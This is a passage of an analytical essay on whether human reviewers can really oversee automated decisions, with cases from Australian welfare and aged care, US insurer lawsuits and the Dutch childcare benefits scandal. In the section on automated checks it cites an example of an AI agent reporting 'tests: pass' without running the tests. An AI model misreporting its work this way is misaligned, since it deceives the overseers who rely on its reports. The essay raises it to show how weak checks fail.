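One of Anderson's 10 recommendations was to change the law so that officials could substitute their own decision when a result is clinically inappropriate or not in the older person's best interests. The department only "noted" this and pointed to the escalation route, which Anderson doubted was sufficient. The government expects to open a further review route for exceptional circumstances in January 2027, and an independent review of the algorithms is due by mid-2027. In November 2026 a Senate committee also called for a law allowing overrides at the point of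 assessment, according to HeadTopics' *Senate Report Calls for Human Override of Support at Home Algorithms*.

Anderson also criticised the department's grasp of the law. Orange City Life's *Watchdog urges human touch to veto aged care decisions* quotes him as saying that the department "may still not" understand key parts of the legal framework it had created. The year before, he had investigated a similar failure in a system where the law did allow officials to choose.

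### A choice that never reached the officials

Many unemployed Australians must search for jobs and attend appointments in return for their benefits. The Targeted Compliance Framework, which began in 2018, sets the penalties for those who don't. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) is responsible for the policy, and Services Australia, the successor to the department that ran Robodebt, pays the benefits. This account comes from the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025).

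People who miss an obligation without a valid reason collect demerits, and after five they can enter a "penalty zone". In that zone, the first failure costs one week's payment and the second costs two. After the third, an official at Services Australia considers whether the person had a reasonable excuse. If the official is not satisfied and records the failure, the software cancels the payment. The person loses four weeks' money and has to apply again. Four weeks' money is about A$1,430 to A$1,670 at the benefit rates the Commonwealth Ombudsman gives for most recipients.

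Until April 2022, this procedure matched the law, under which the decision-maker "must" reduce or cancel the payment of someone who had persistently failed without an excuse. Parliament then replaced "must" with "may". After rejecting an excuse, an official now had to ask whether cancellation was appropriate. For instance, someone who missed a morning appointment but turned up that afternoon might have no good excuse and still not deserve to lose a month's income.

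Nobody changed the software, so recording the failure still cancelled the payment immediately and left the official no chance to consider the extra question. The officials did not try to consider it either, because neither agency had changed the procedures to tell them about it. They were making a real decision about the excuse, so an observer could easily have concluded that a human was in charge of the cancellation.

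The cancellations affected 964 people. IDM's *Automated Decisions Breached Law for Thousands* gives 9,642, evidently because the Ombudsman's overview prints a footnote number 2 directly after 964. The timeline in the same document gives 964, as does AAP's *Welfare recipient payments were unlawfully cancelled*. The cancellations were unlawful because no official considered these people's circumstances, though some of them might have lost their payments anyway if one had.

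### Why neither the drafters nor the operators noticed

DEWR's policy staff, who wanted the amendment, did not think of it as a change. They told the Ombudsman it was meant to "better reflect existing practice", and the memorandum accompanying the bill indicated that processes would stay the same. The staff knew that software carried out the cancellations and assumed the department's lawyers did too.

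The lawyers assumed that the policy staff understood what the new wording would do. They did not consider its effect on automated cancellations, and later said that the amendment had never been designed to support automation. Each team therefore relied on the other to check the new wording against the software. The Ombudsman thought that, because the new discretion was so broad, the lawyers should have asked how officials would use it. DEWR also had a specific reason to be careful, because its IT staff had discovered in April 2020 that a system fault was keeping people in the penalty zone too long.

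Services Australia came closest to finding the problem. After receiving a draft of the bill in April 2021, its staff asked for more detail about the removal of "must" and said it was "critically important" to meet. DEWR met them within days and repeated that the bill would support existing processes without changing them. Services Australia raised no further concern, and it could not give the Ombudsman any record of how it had satisfied itself. The bill was large, and its introduction to Parliament was only a month away.

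Once the law was in force, the agencies' quality checks were unlikely to find the mistake. DEWR tested whether the software followed its business rules, which nobody had updated. Services Australia had a system for identifying decisions that legislation did not support, but its staff believed these cancellations were lawful, so they had no reason to flag them. A test that started from the wording of the Act would have shown that the law allowed a choice that the software did not.

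As another safeguard, the same Act required DEWR's secretary, the department's most senior official, to make a digital protections framework covering matters such as natural justice and transparency. She deferred it after the Robodebt Royal Commission reported, to keep it consistent with work across government. More than three years after the Act, the framework still did not exist. The Ombudsman pointed out that she could have made it and revised it later.

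### Ten months between the warning and the pause

Outside lawyers raised the problem in September 2023 while advising DEWR on something else. The department took almost six weeks to formally request initial advice. It received a draft in March 2024 and paused the cancellations on 4 July, almost ten months after the warning. The final advice arrived in September 2024.

This was partly because DEWR treated the matter as a legal question to settle before acting. It held meetings, consulted advisers and considered drafts, but the Commonwealth Ombudsman found that weeks, and in one case several months, passed without substantive progress. Meanwhile, the cancellations continued by default because stopping them required a decision.

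The Ombudsman accepted that it was unclear whether DEWR should have paused in September 2023, when it knew only that there was a risk. He was much more critical of the period after March 2024, when the department knew from the draft advice that the problem was highly likely. He thought that by continuing, it appeared to have passed the risk to job seekers. A mistaken pause would have done less harm than continuing did, which supports his criticism. If DEWR had paused and the cancellations had proved lawful, some people would have kept benefits a little longer. Because it didn't pause, people already living below the poverty line were unlawfully deprived of a month's income.

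DEWR made no public announcement when it stopped the cancellations, and it did not brief the Ombudsman until late November. Another 45 people had automated cancellations after the July pause under a separate provision, about reconnecting with employment services, which DEWR did not suspend until 24 September. The department accepted all the Ombudsman's recommendations and began reviewing each case and paying compensation.

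Deloitte, which reviewed the system for DEWR, concluded in June 2025 that it could not give assurance about the integrity or appropriateness of the software's decisions. Changing the software alone would not repair such a system. Officials would also need instructions about the new question, time to consider it, and a way to record that they had rejected an excuse but kept the payment going.

### When software limits the reasons

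A milder restriction lets reviewers decide the result but shapes the reasoning they can record. In the United States, state examiners use the Social Security Administration's electronic Claims Analysis Tool (eCAT) when deciding claims for federal disability benefits.

Under federal rules, the examiner of these claims first asks whether the claimant is working at a substantial level, then whether the impairment is severe, and then whether it meets or equals one on an official list. If those answers do not settle the claim, she asks whether the claimant could do their past work and then whether they could do any other work. eCAT guides her through the analysis, selecting questions based on her earlier answers, and assembles a written explanation of the decision.

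This makes an examiner less likely to skip a required step or write an explanation that contradicts her own findings, and it lets anyone reviewing the claim follow how she reached the result. But she may have a doubt that does not fit any of the questions on the screen. For example, she may think that two modest impairments together make steady work impossible, while the software makes it easier to discuss them separately. She can still allow the claim, which an Australian aged care assessor could not do. However, an explanation that fits the software's questions takes less effort to write, and that may influence which result she chooses.

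### How to test whether a reviewer can decide

For any system, an auditor can ask whether the reviewer is able to reach a different result, and whether anyone has ever done so.

To answer the first question, the auditor should give a reviewer a realistic test case and ask her to override the output. Reading the law or the job description will not answer it, because from April 2022 the legislation gave Services Australia's officials a choice that they did not have in practice. The test case there could have been the job seeker who missed a morning appointment and came in the same afternoon. An official would have recorded no reasonable excuse, then tried to keep the payment running, and the software would have cancelled it. This test would have exposed the fault on the day the new law took effect, provided that the test's designer had read the Act and not just the business rules.

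Testing whether a reviewer can change a result requires following the case through to the payment or service. In aged care, an assessor can send a result to the department for review, but we also need to know whether the funding changes afterwards, who can change it, and whether the assessor must alter a truthful answer to get it changed.

To answer the second question, an auditor needs to know how many cases a reviewer examined and in how many she replaced the system's result. If she replaced none over thousands of cases, the auditor should suspect that the power to change results does not exist or that nobody knows about it. Under the Targeted Compliance Framework, the relevant count was the number of people who kept their payments without an accepted excuse, and the software ensured that there were none. The law prevents aged care assessors from changing any results, but the department's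 reviewers had changed 132 by June 2026. Those changes were limited to people who knew they could ask for a review and persisted with it.

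## Reviewers who have too little time or independence

A reviewer may have the power to change a result but be unable to use it, because her employer sends her more cases than she can read or penalises her for disagreeing with the software. In lawsuits in the United States, patients have accused the health insurer Cigna of letting its doctors deny claims at about one a second, and others have accused UnitedHealth Group of disciplining staff who departed from a computer's prediction. Both companies are contesting the lawsuits, and neither case had reached trial by the autumn of 2026.

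### When cases arrive faster than anyone can check them

Romanchuk and Bondar use their definitions of authority and capacity to model overload in any queue of decisions. G is the rate at which decisions needing approval arrive, and H is the rate at which a person can properly verify them. If G is no greater than H, the reviewer can examine every case. As G rises above H, she has less time for each. Once the ratio of G to H passes a threshold, τ, she no longer has the minimum time needed to work out what the system did, and her approval becomes a formality.

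Suppose a reviewer at the benefits agency works 420 minutes a day and needs 12 minutes to check a claim properly, including opening the wage records and comparing the dates. She can then properly check H = 35 claims a day.

| Claims sent per day (G) | G/H | Time per claim | Share she could check properly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | 1 | 12 minutes | 100% |
| 70 | 2 | 6 minutes | 50% |
| 140 | 4 | 3 minutes | 25% |
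| 700 | 20 | 36 seconds | 5% |

With 36 seconds, she has no time to open the wage records that show the mother's two March paydays.

Romanchuk and Bondar define the resulting responsibility vacuum in logical notation, where D is a decision and E is any person or body:

ResponsibilityVacuum(D) ⇔ Occurred(D) ∧ ∀E: ¬(Authority(E, D) ∧ Capacity(E, D))

A vacuum exists when a decision takes effect and nobody has both authority over it and the capacity to review it. The definition applies to each decision separately, so a reviewer who spends 12 minutes on one claim and ten seconds on the next may leave a vacuum only for the second.

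Romanchuk and Bondar expect decisions to be approved without anyone understanding them wherever each decision needs an individual's sign-off, nobody is responsible for the whole batch, and the organisation values speed over depth. They limit this claim to decisions that are irreversible or would have serious consequences if wrong. The reviewer relies on automated checks, and those checks rely on the system's own report that it has finished its work. If something goes wrong, an investigator who asks why the decision went through finds that everyone followed the procedure.

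They give no measurements for their model. They don't estimate the threshold, τ, and say the argument only requires that one exists. That may be enough for the argument, but a manager can't use it to work out whether 140 claims a day is too many. They also say, without data, that proper review stops suddenly once the threshold is passed. A reviewer with 70 claims could instead check half of them properly and approve the rest with little or no checking, in which case review would get worse gradually.

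The model also fits a benefits agency less well than a software company, because AI agents can multiply the code awaiting approval almost without limit, while an agency has a finite number of claimants. The agency would need 20 reviewers to check 700 claims a day at 12 minutes each. It may decide that 20 salaries are too many, but that is a decision about money. Calling proper review "structurally impossible", as Romanchuk and Bondar do for their own case, would excuse that decision too easily.

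### Why more automated checks can weaken a review

An organisation that discovers errors often adds another automated check. Romanchuk and Bondar argue that the added check can make the human reviewer's work worse if her time stays the same.

Suppose the agency adds three green ticks to her screen, showing that the claimant's identity matches, the form is complete and the income agrees with the employer's report. All three would be correct in the mother's case, but none would show whether two paydays fell in one month. Reading the ticks takes a second and reading the wage records takes several minutes, so a reviewer in a hurry reads only the ticks. Romanchuk and Bondar also expect habits to adapt. Once an office treats reading the ticks as the job, its reviewers stop opening the records, and H falls even though nobody has cut staff or hours.

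Some checks verify very little. Romanchuk and Bondar give the example of a program that accepts work from an AI agent if the agent's report contains the text "tests: pass". The agent can produce that text without running the tests. A benefits agency would have the same problem if its software filled in "evidence considered" by default.

The claim is narrower than it first sounds, because Romanchuk and Bondar accept that automated checks catch the errors they are built to catch. Adding checks could therefore reduce the number of wrong decisions while also leaving fewer people who understand any given decision. The kind of check also matters, because a green tick gives the reviewer a reason to stop looking, while a flag such as "two wage payments in March" would show her where to look, and 36 seconds might then be enough.

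### Denials at one a second

According to HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of health insurers, the patients allege in their complaint that Cigna's PxDx system let the company's doctors deny claims in batches at about one a second. The legal publisher JD Supra summarises the allegation as automatic denial without opening patients' files. The overloaded benefits reviewer has about 35 times as long for each claim as a doctor working at the alleged pace.

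If the patients prove that the doctors worked as fast as alleged, how much the speed matters will depend on what the doctors were supposed to check. When a policy plainly excludes a test, a doctor could correctly refuse payment for a whole batch of claims without reading any patient's history. But when the refusal depends on whether this patient needed the test, no doctor can judge that in a second. The alleged speed would therefore be strong evidence that nobody exercised medical judgement, but much weaker evidence about how many of the denials were wrong.

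On 30 October 2026, the patients asked a federal court in California to let them sue Cigna on behalf of 3 million people (Hoff, 2026, *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit*). The court's April *Scheduling Order* (2026) had set deadlines of 15 October for this request and 23 December for Cigna to oppose it. Since the patients filed after 15 October, the later dates may have moved too.

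Insurers were denying claims quickly before they had software like this. In WLRN's *The 'unintended consequences' of using AI in health insurance coverage decisions*, Jude Odu, a healthcare technology expert who worked in UnitedHealthcare's appeals and denials department early in his career, recalls that nurses and a medical director would discuss a case for "maybe 30 seconds" before the director denied it. One man's recollection can't show how common this was. Still, judging what automation changed requires comparing it with the insurer's earlier process, in which a doctor may not have read the whole file carefully.

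### The alleged target in the UnitedHealth case

The lawsuit against UnitedHealth concerns Medicare Advantage, a program in which private companies use public money to provide health insurance to older Americans. After a hospital stay, a patient may need weeks of care in a nursing facility, in a rehabilitation hospital or at home. The insurer often decides how long to pay for this *post-acute care* while the patient is still receiving it.

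UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth built a tool called nH Predict. According to the plaintiffs' *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024), it compares a patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function with a database of six million patients, then estimates the length of stay and a discharge date. The plaintiffs allege that the company set a target of keeping nursing-facility stays within 1 per cent of the predicted days, and that it disciplined and dismissed employees who deviated from the prediction, even when a patient needed more care. They cite reporting by the health news outlet STAT, and HEALTH CARE un-covered attributes the target to naviHealth's internal documents. UnitedHealth Group denies all these allegations in its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026).

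A target like this would take away a reviewer's independence even if she had plenty of time. On a predicted stay of 20 days, 1 per cent is less than five hours, so a reviewer who thought a patient needed three more days could not approve them without missing the target. If the company instead averaged over her caseload, 100 such patients would give her 20 spare days. Six three-day extensions would use 18 of them, and to approve a seventh she would have to send other patients home earlier than predicted. An auditor who tested the software would find that it let her approve longer stays, but would need to look at her appraisal to see why she didn't.

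The Hospitalist reports that a naviHealth spokesperson told Bloomberg Law that the lawsuit had no merit and that the company did not use the model to make coverage determinations. The second claim could be literally true even if the plaintiffs are right about the target. A doctor could formally make every determination while the employees who prepared the cases tried to match the model's prediction.

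The lawsuit is named for Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old from Wisconsin who broke his leg and ankle in 2022. HEALTH CARE un-covered reports that the insurer paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation and that his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died. UnitedHealth Group accepts that his medical records show the fractures, that someone appealed on his behalf, and that it did not cover the services he received after the denial. It denies using the model in place of medical professionals.

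### What the 90 per cent figure and the other evidence show

The plaintiffs accuse UnitedHealth of relying on a model that it knows has a "90% error rate". They base this on an allegation that patients overturn more than 90 per cent of denials through internal appeals or before federal administrative judges. They make that allegation "upon information and belief", which means they believe it but do not claim to know it first-hand. Even if accurate, the figure covers only the denials that people appealed, so it can't be the model's error rate. UnitedHealth Group denies the allegation and adds that the figure appears to concern Medicare Advantage plans across the whole market.

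The plaintiffs also say that only about 0.2 per cent of policyholders appeal. They cite a study by the health research organisation KFF of 2021 claims, which covered Affordable Care Act marketplace plans and not Medicare Advantage. The press has widely repeated both numbers, often without these qualifications.

The evidence that the tool coincided with less care is better. Becker's Hospital Review's *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case* cites a 2024 Senate investigation that found UnitedHealth's denial rate for post-acute care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict. American Council on Science and Health's *The AIgorithm That Said No* describes a peer-reviewed study that found a 13 per cent reduction in post-acute coverage. Patients were about as likely as before to enter a nursing facility, but stayed for less time. Stays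 of more than 30 days fell by 7.1 percentage points, or 56 per cent, which implies a drop from roughly 13 per cent of stays to under 6 per cent.

Shorter stays could mean that patients lost care they needed or that facilities had been keeping some people too long. The reductions were larger in for-profit facilities, which fits the second explanation if their owners had a financial reason to prolong stays. To learn about the reviewers, we would need to know how often employees disagreed with a prediction and what happened to those who did.

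### Who made the decision, according to the contract

In February 2025, John Tunheim, a federal judge in Minnesota, dismissed most of the claims but let those for breach of contract proceed (Clough, 2025, *UnitedHealth Can't Escape All Claims In AI Denial Suit*). According to Becker's Payer Issues' *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*, these claims rest on plan documents that promised members that clinical staff and physicians would make coverage decisions. To win on this point, the plaintiffs therefore have to show that those staff and physicians did not really make the decisions, but they don't have to show that nH Predict was inaccurate.

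A signed denial would not show whether the physician reached her own view or followed the prediction out of haste or fear for her job. A court would need evidence of how long physicians spent on cases, what they read and whether they were free to disagree.

In March 2026 a magistrate judge ordered the company to give the plaintiffs information about how it built nH Predict, whether it designed the tool to replace doctors, and who sat on its internal AI Review Board, according to HEALTH CARE un-covered. Becker's Hospital Review reports that the judge refused requests for the source code and for all employee disciplinary records. The second refusal may make it harder to prove that the company punished employees for deviating from the tool's prediction.

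In *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion for Leave* (2026), the plaintiffs also argue that members paid premiums for a promised claims-review process, that the company used nH Predict instead, and that the insurance was therefore worth less than its price. Under this unusual theory, human review is part of what members bought, so a member might have overpaid even if the insurer never wrongly denied her a claim.

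On 1 September, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota allowed the company to amend its answer and gave the plaintiffs until 14 October to disclose their experts (*Scheduling Order*, 2026). The company filed its new answer on 4 September, stating that the court had not certified a class. The latest filing in Georgetown Law's litigation tracker is another scheduling order, from 18 September. The plaintiffs had not yet had to prove the 1 per cent target, the discipline or the reversal rate at trial.

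### Why people miss errors even when they have time

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a system's output without enough independent checking. An overloaded reviewer relies on the summary because she has no time to do more, which Romanchuk and Bondar insist is not a bias. A reviewer with automation bias could open the file but doesn't. Hiring more staff solves the overload but may do little about the bias.

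Ahmed, Anni and Rony (2026), in *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration*, review research from healthcare, journalism, education, defence and other fields, and report that people tend to approve outputs that are fluent, confident and seemingly objective. People also reject accurate systems after seeing them fail once, a mistake known as *algorithm aversion*. Telling reviewers to be more sceptical may therefore help them catch some errors but also lead them to overturn some correct results.

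Some obvious remedies can backfire. Ahmed and colleagues describe how a detailed explanation of an output can give a busy clinician so much to read that she just trusts the result. Frequent warnings lead staff to ignore the important ones. A job of watching and clicking makes a person less aware of what is going on, and years of relying on a system can erode the skill needed to notice its mistakes. An agency that tested a reviewer in her first month would therefore have to test her again later. Ahmed and colleagues think reviewers need regular feedback to learn the system's weaknesses and their own. They propose an account of how these problems interact and want others to test it.

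An organisation can test its own reviewers by planting errors. Suppose the benefits agency gives a reviewer 1,000 closed claims and makes the result wrong in 50 of them. She corrects 30 of the errors but also overturns 19 of the 950 correct results. Her review reduces the number of wrong results from 50 to 39, while a colleague who approves everything leaves all 50 in place.

If the agency looked only at overall accuracy, it would barely notice the difference between the two reviewers, because the first is right in 96.1 per cent of cases and her colleague in 95 per cent. It has to count the errors each reviewer catches and the correct results each overturns. If the first reviewer had overturned 5 per cent of the correct results instead of 2 per cent, there would have been more wrong results after her review than before it.

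To find out why reviewers miss errors, the agency could repeat the test, giving some reviewers 36 seconds per claim and others 12 minutes. If the extra time made no difference, the agency could ask reviewers to write down their own answer before seeing the system's. If they still missed the errors, the file might not contain the information they needed, for example because an employer reported only a yearly total.

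### Whether oversight policies ask for the impossible

Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, argued in 2022 that people cannot do what human oversight policies require of them. If he is right, such a policy can do more harm than having none. An agency may adopt software that it would otherwise consider too unreliable because it expects a person to catch the mistakes. That person then misses them and may be blamed.

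People are bad at one kind of review but may be much better at others. A reviewer who watches a stream of mostly correct results and sees only the information the software used has little to contribute. The compliance officers whom Robodebt replaced could obtain pay records that the computer did not have. In Australia, the officials who review contested aged care decisions, and who often change them, learn what to look for from the people affected. These examples suggest that officials can correct a computer's results when they have new information and someone has given them a reason to look, though neither example is a controlled experiment.

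This reply supports a policy that requires an organisation to show that its reviewers catch errors before it relies on them to make a doubtful system acceptable, but not a policy that only requires a person to be present. If it could not show this, the organisation would have to improve the system, change the reviewers' job or stop using the software for that decision.

### Smaller volumes, samples and ownership of whole batches

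Romanchuk and Bondar see three options for an organisation whose reviewers can't keep up. It can limit the number of decisions, make someone responsible for whole batches or the whole system, or openly let the system decide and accept liability for the results. They concede that the last option leaves no one who understands the individual decisions, but it is at least more honest than presenting a clerk's cursory approval as a safeguard.

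The agency can limit the number of reviews without processing fewer claims. If 630 of the 700 daily results leave a payment unchanged and 70 stop or reduce one, two reviewers could examine all 70 properly. The agency would miss errors among the other 630, including overpayments that might later become debts, but it would not stop or reduce anyone's payment without a proper check.

Sampling needs fewer staff but helps fewer people directly. One reviewer could choose 35 of the 700 results at random and give each the full 12 minutes. If 4 per cent of the results are wrong, there are 28 errors a day, and her sample will contain 1.4 of them on average. A hurried reviewer who glanced at all 700 and caught a tenth of the errors would correct about three. Sampling is therefore worth doing only if someone acts on what it reveals about the cases outside the sample.

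This is possible because software repeats its mistakes. Once the reviewer finds a benefit that stopped because two paydays fell in one month, the agency can search for every claim with the same pattern, restore the payments and change the rule. Rare errors take longer to find. An error that affects 1 claim in 200 has a 16 per cent chance of appearing in a day's sample and a 97 per cent chance within 20 working days, by which time it will have affected about 70 people.

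The owner of a batch would act on these findings. Romanchuk and Bondar describe this person as responsible for outcomes instead of individual decisions, and say they must accept that some decisions will be wrong. The owner needs to understand the rules, see the sample results and have the power to hold back a batch before it takes effect.

She could also have a safeguard that stops decisions automatically. Romanchuk and Bondar compare overloaded reviewers to the supervisors of high-frequency trading, where computers acted faster than the people nominally in charge could follow, and regulators later introduced circuit breakers that halt trading. A benefits agency could have its software suspend all terminations whenever the daily number doubles, until the owner finds out why.

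None of these arrangements will work if the organisation punishes disagreement. An insurer could use predicted lengths of stay to plan how many beds it will need, if it kept the predictions out of staff appraisals and judged reviewers by whether they caught planted errors. Someone also has to be available for individual cases. A batch owner may be satisfied with results that are 96 per cent correct, but a mother whose claim is among the other 4 per cent needs a person who can spend 12 minutes on it and restart her payment.

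## Responsibility divided among departments, suppliers and committees

When an organisation splits a decision into parts, it can also leave no one accountable for the whole. In the mother's case, a policy unit set the income limit, an outside company wrote the code that adds up wages by calendar month, her employer reported the wages, and a technician ran the overnight batch. They can all show that they did their part properly, but none of them decided that a woman whose wages arrived a day early should lose her benefit, or had the job of noticing that she would.

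### The problem of many hands

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum warned in 1996 that computers were eroding accountability and described four barriers to finding someone who would answer for a harm. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which she co-wrote, updates her analysis for machine learning.

The best known of the barriers is the *problem of many hands*. When many people contribute to a system, the person whose action most visibly led to a harm is often not the person who made the decision behind it. An investigator of the mother's case would find the technician's batch at once but might need months to learn who chose calendar months. Nissenbaum saw this problem at several levels. A software company may have no single person in charge of all design decisions. Different groups of engineers write separate modules, often on top of modules from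 other companies. The finished program exchanges data with other programs, and sometimes the hardware fails too.

The other barriers are closer to excuses. People call an error a "bug" and treat bugs as inevitable, so nobody has to answer for them. Or they blame the computer, which Nissenbaum likened to blaming the bullet in a shooting, because the bullet helped cause the death but had no intent. Software companies also claim strong ownership of their products but use licence terms to refuse liability for any damage, which she called "ownership without liability".

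These excuses can become less convincing once programmers have a tool that catches a certain kind of error, because leaving that error in then looks careless. But Cooper and colleagues think machine learning has also given developers new excuses, because everyone expects a statistical model to make some mistakes. They imagine a model that detects tumours with 94 per cent accuracy. If it misses a patient's cancer, its developers can say the miss falls within the expected 6 per cent. If the patient objects that a percentage doesn't explain this particular error, the developers can call it a bug. Either way, they avoid saying who decided that 94 per cent was good enough. A benefits agency could do the same with a batch of results that is 96 per cent correct.

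### How a voting rule dilutes responsibility

Suppose the agency responds to its mistakes by sending each termination to a committee. *Responsibility and Blame*, by the computer scientists Chockler and Halpern, gives a way to calculate how this changes each member's responsibility.

They start from a problem with the usual test of causation, which asks whether the outcome would have been different without a person's action. If a candidate wins an election 11–0, no single vote made a difference, so by that test none of the voters caused the victory. Chockler and Halpern instead ask how many other votes would have to change before this one decided the result. They define a person's degree of responsibility as

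1/(k + 1)

where k is the smallest number of other choices that must change before the outcome depends on hers. In the 11–0 election, five other voters would have to switch to make the result 6–5, so each voter has a degree of 1/6. If the real result is 6–5, k is zero and each of the six winning voters has a degree of 1. Anyone who did not help cause the outcome has a degree of 0.

Now suppose five reviewers all approve the termination of the mother's benefit.

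| Rule for blocking a termination | Others who must change (k) | Degree for each reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Any one reviewer can block it | 0 | 1 |
| Three of the five must object | 2 | 1/3 |
| All five must object | 4 | 1/5 |

If any one of n reviewers can stop a decision, each reviewer who approves it has a degree of responsibility of 1, however large n is. If all n must object to stop it, each has a degree of 1/n. Each member of a committee of 20 would therefore have a degree of 1 under the first rule and 1/20 under the second.

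Degrees of responsibility don't have to add up to 1. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014), a later paper that restates the definition, notes that they do not behave like probabilities. Five reviewers with vetoes each have a degree of 1, for a total of 5, so none of them can claim less responsibility because the other four also signed.

Chockler and Halpern distinguish a person's degree of responsibility from her degree of blame, which is roughly the degree of responsibility she should expect to have, given what she knows before she acts. In their example, ten marksmen shoot at a prisoner, but only one has live bullets and none of them knows which. The one with live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but each has a degree of blame of 1/10.

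We can apply this to a reviewer who can veto terminations and knows that 4 per cent of them are wrong, but not which ones. When she approves a termination, her degree of blame for wrongful termination is 0.04. If she should have opened the wage records, which would have shown her the two March paydays, her degree of blame in the mother's case is close to 1. Chockler and Halpern note that legal arguments often depend on what someone should have known.

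The measure leaves out a person's intentions and available alternatives, so its inventors do not offer it as a measure of moral responsibility. It also counts every change equally unless the modeller rules some out. Persuading a junior colleague to object and persuading a minister to change the law would each add one to k.

### Procedures that leave no one responsible

Under Chockler and Halpern's measure, every reviewer who approved the mother's termination has at least a small share of responsibility. In *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms*, Jiang and Naumov (2025) use a stricter test, under which a person is responsible for a bad outcome only if she could have prevented it whatever the others did. The test is their version of the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's principle that people are morally responsible only if they could have done otherwise.

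Under some procedures, nobody passes this test. In many US states, a prisoner on death row gets clemency only if a board and the governor both support it. Suppose both refuse, the state executes the prisoner, and DNA evidence later proves him innocent. Neither the board nor the governor could have saved him alone, because each needed the other's support. Jiang and Naumov call this a responsibility gap. Matthias used the same term for cases where a machine's makers could not predict its behavior, but human decision-makers can create a gap without any machine.

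The opposite problem arises when several people could each have prevented the harm. If fish in a river die only when two factories both pollute it, each factory could have saved them by not polluting, so both are responsible. Jiang and Naumov call this *diffusion*. They also consider it a defect, because each factory can blame the other, and a bystander who knows that somebody else could intervene may not act.

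Changing the order of decisions sometimes leaves exactly one person responsible for a failure, instead of no one or several people. Jiang and Naumov imagine a dance team of one woman, Ann, and two men, Bob and Charles, who each own a red, a white and a blue costume. The organisers disqualify the team unless a man and a woman wear the same colour. If all three choose without consulting each other and nobody matches, none of them could have guaranteed a match, so no one is responsible. If Ann chooses first, either man could have matched her, so both are responsible. If the men choose first, only Ann can guarantee a match, so she alone is responsible for a failure.

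For people who act in a fixed order and know what the others have already done, the definition is

Rᵢ = ¬γ ∧ ∃vᵢ ∀vᵢ₊₁ … ∀vₙ γ

Here γ is the requirement that everyone should have met, such as restarting a wrongly stopped payment, and vᵢ is the i-th person's choice. The formula is true if the requirement was not met (¬γ) and the i-th person could have made a choice (∃vᵢ) that met it no matter what the people after her chose (∀vᵢ₊₁ … ∀vₙ).

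The benefits agency could arrange its restarts in any of these ways:

| Who can restart the payment | Who is responsible if it stays stopped |
|---|---|
| The caseworker and then the manager must both agree | Nobody, if the caseworker refuses; the manager, if she agrees and he refuses |
| Either of them can restart it alone | Both |
| The caseworker advises and the manager decides | The manager |

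Requiring two signatures to approve a payment is a useful safeguard because either person can block a mistake, but requiring two signatures to correct a mistake creates the gap from the clemency case. A good procedure gives the final decision to someone who can still put things right, whatever earlier participants did. However, the definition covers only authority, so a manager who has thirty seconds per file is still listed as responsible in the table.

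Checking a complicated procedure for these defects is hard. Jiang and Naumov prove that when a formula describes the procedure, testing for gaps is Π₃-complete, so no efficient general method is known. Testing for diffusion is Π₂-complete, a somewhat easier class, and to their surprise so is testing for both defects at once. They conclude that an organisation cannot design a good procedure by trial and error. That is too pessimistic for most offices. Five people with a yes-or-no choice produce only 32 combinations, which an analyst could check in an afternoon, although 30 people would produce more than a billion.

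### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

In the Netherlands, the tax office wrongly demanded that tens of thousands of families repay childcare benefit. The office paid the benefit in advance and checked entitlement afterwards. From 2013 it used a risk model that learned from past cases and scored applications for the likelihood of error or fraud. Amnesty International's 2021 report *Xenophobic Machines* describes how officials examined the highest-scoring applications by hand but received no information about why the scores were high.

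An official in that position knows only that something may be wrong. She can't check the reason for the suspicion and dismiss it, so she has to look for a fault herself, and a file with years of childcare invoices often contains one. The Dutch data protection authority later found that for part of this period the model had unlawfully used Dutch citizenship, or the lack of it, as an indicator of risk, which an official could not have discounted if she didn't know about it.

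The recovery rule turned small faults into large debts. Parents had to pay part of the childcare costs themselves, and if they could not prove that they had paid their full share, the tax office reclaimed the whole year's benefit. To use invented figures, a father who received €10,000 in benefit and could prove only €1,300 of his €1,500 contribution would have had to repay the full €10,000. Some families owed tens of thousands of euros, and the tax office denied many of them an affordable repayment plan because it had labelled their conduct deliberate or grossly negligent.

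The model selected only some of these families. Fraud teams also investigated childminding agencies and stopped the benefits of the parents who used them, with or without evidence against a particular parent. The tax office could therefore have switched off the model and still ruined many people through the recovery rule.

Each institution had a reason to think the rule was somebody else's concern. The tax office said the law left it no choice. The Ministry of Social Affairs was responsible for that law and the Ministry of Finance for the tax office, so each was only partly responsible for complaints that the law was too harsh in practice. Parliament had passed the law without a general exception for hardship, and after a much-publicised benefit fraud in 2013 many of its members wanted stricter enforcement. Parents who went to court eventually reached the Council of State, the highest court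 for such disputes. For years it accepted the tax office's reading of the law, and the tax office could then cite the court's judgments as proof that it was right.

In October 2019 the Council of State reversed its position and ruled that the tax office could reclaim an amount in proportion to the fault, although parliament had not amended the relevant provisions. If the new reading was correct, the tax office and the court could have adopted it years earlier. Ministers could also have ordered a milder policy, and parliament could have rewritten the law. Each could have ended the all-or-nothing rule alone, so each had a degree of responsibility of 1 by Chockler and Halpern's measure. Several institutions were responsible, which Jiang and Naumov call diffusion, and each could blame another.

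That conclusion applies to institutions, but not to everyone inside them. A single member of parliament could not have rewritten the law, and her share of the responsibility would depend on how many colleagues she needed to persuade. Some individuals tried to stop the injustice. In 2017 Sandra Palmen, a legal adviser at the tax office, wrote in a memo that the office had treated one group of parents wrongly and should compensate them. She could understand the decisions but had no authority to reverse them, and her superiors did not follow her advice.

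*Unprecedented Injustice*, a parliamentary committee report published in December 2020, criticised the tax office, ministers, parliament and the courts. The government resigned the next month. This met Bovens's definition of accountability, because the committee had questioned officials and ministers in public and judged their conduct, and the cabinet faced a consequence. But the resignation came two months before a scheduled election, after which Mark Rutte returned as prime minister. Because it was collective, it also did not settle who was accountable for any particular family's debt.

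### When an outside company builds the system

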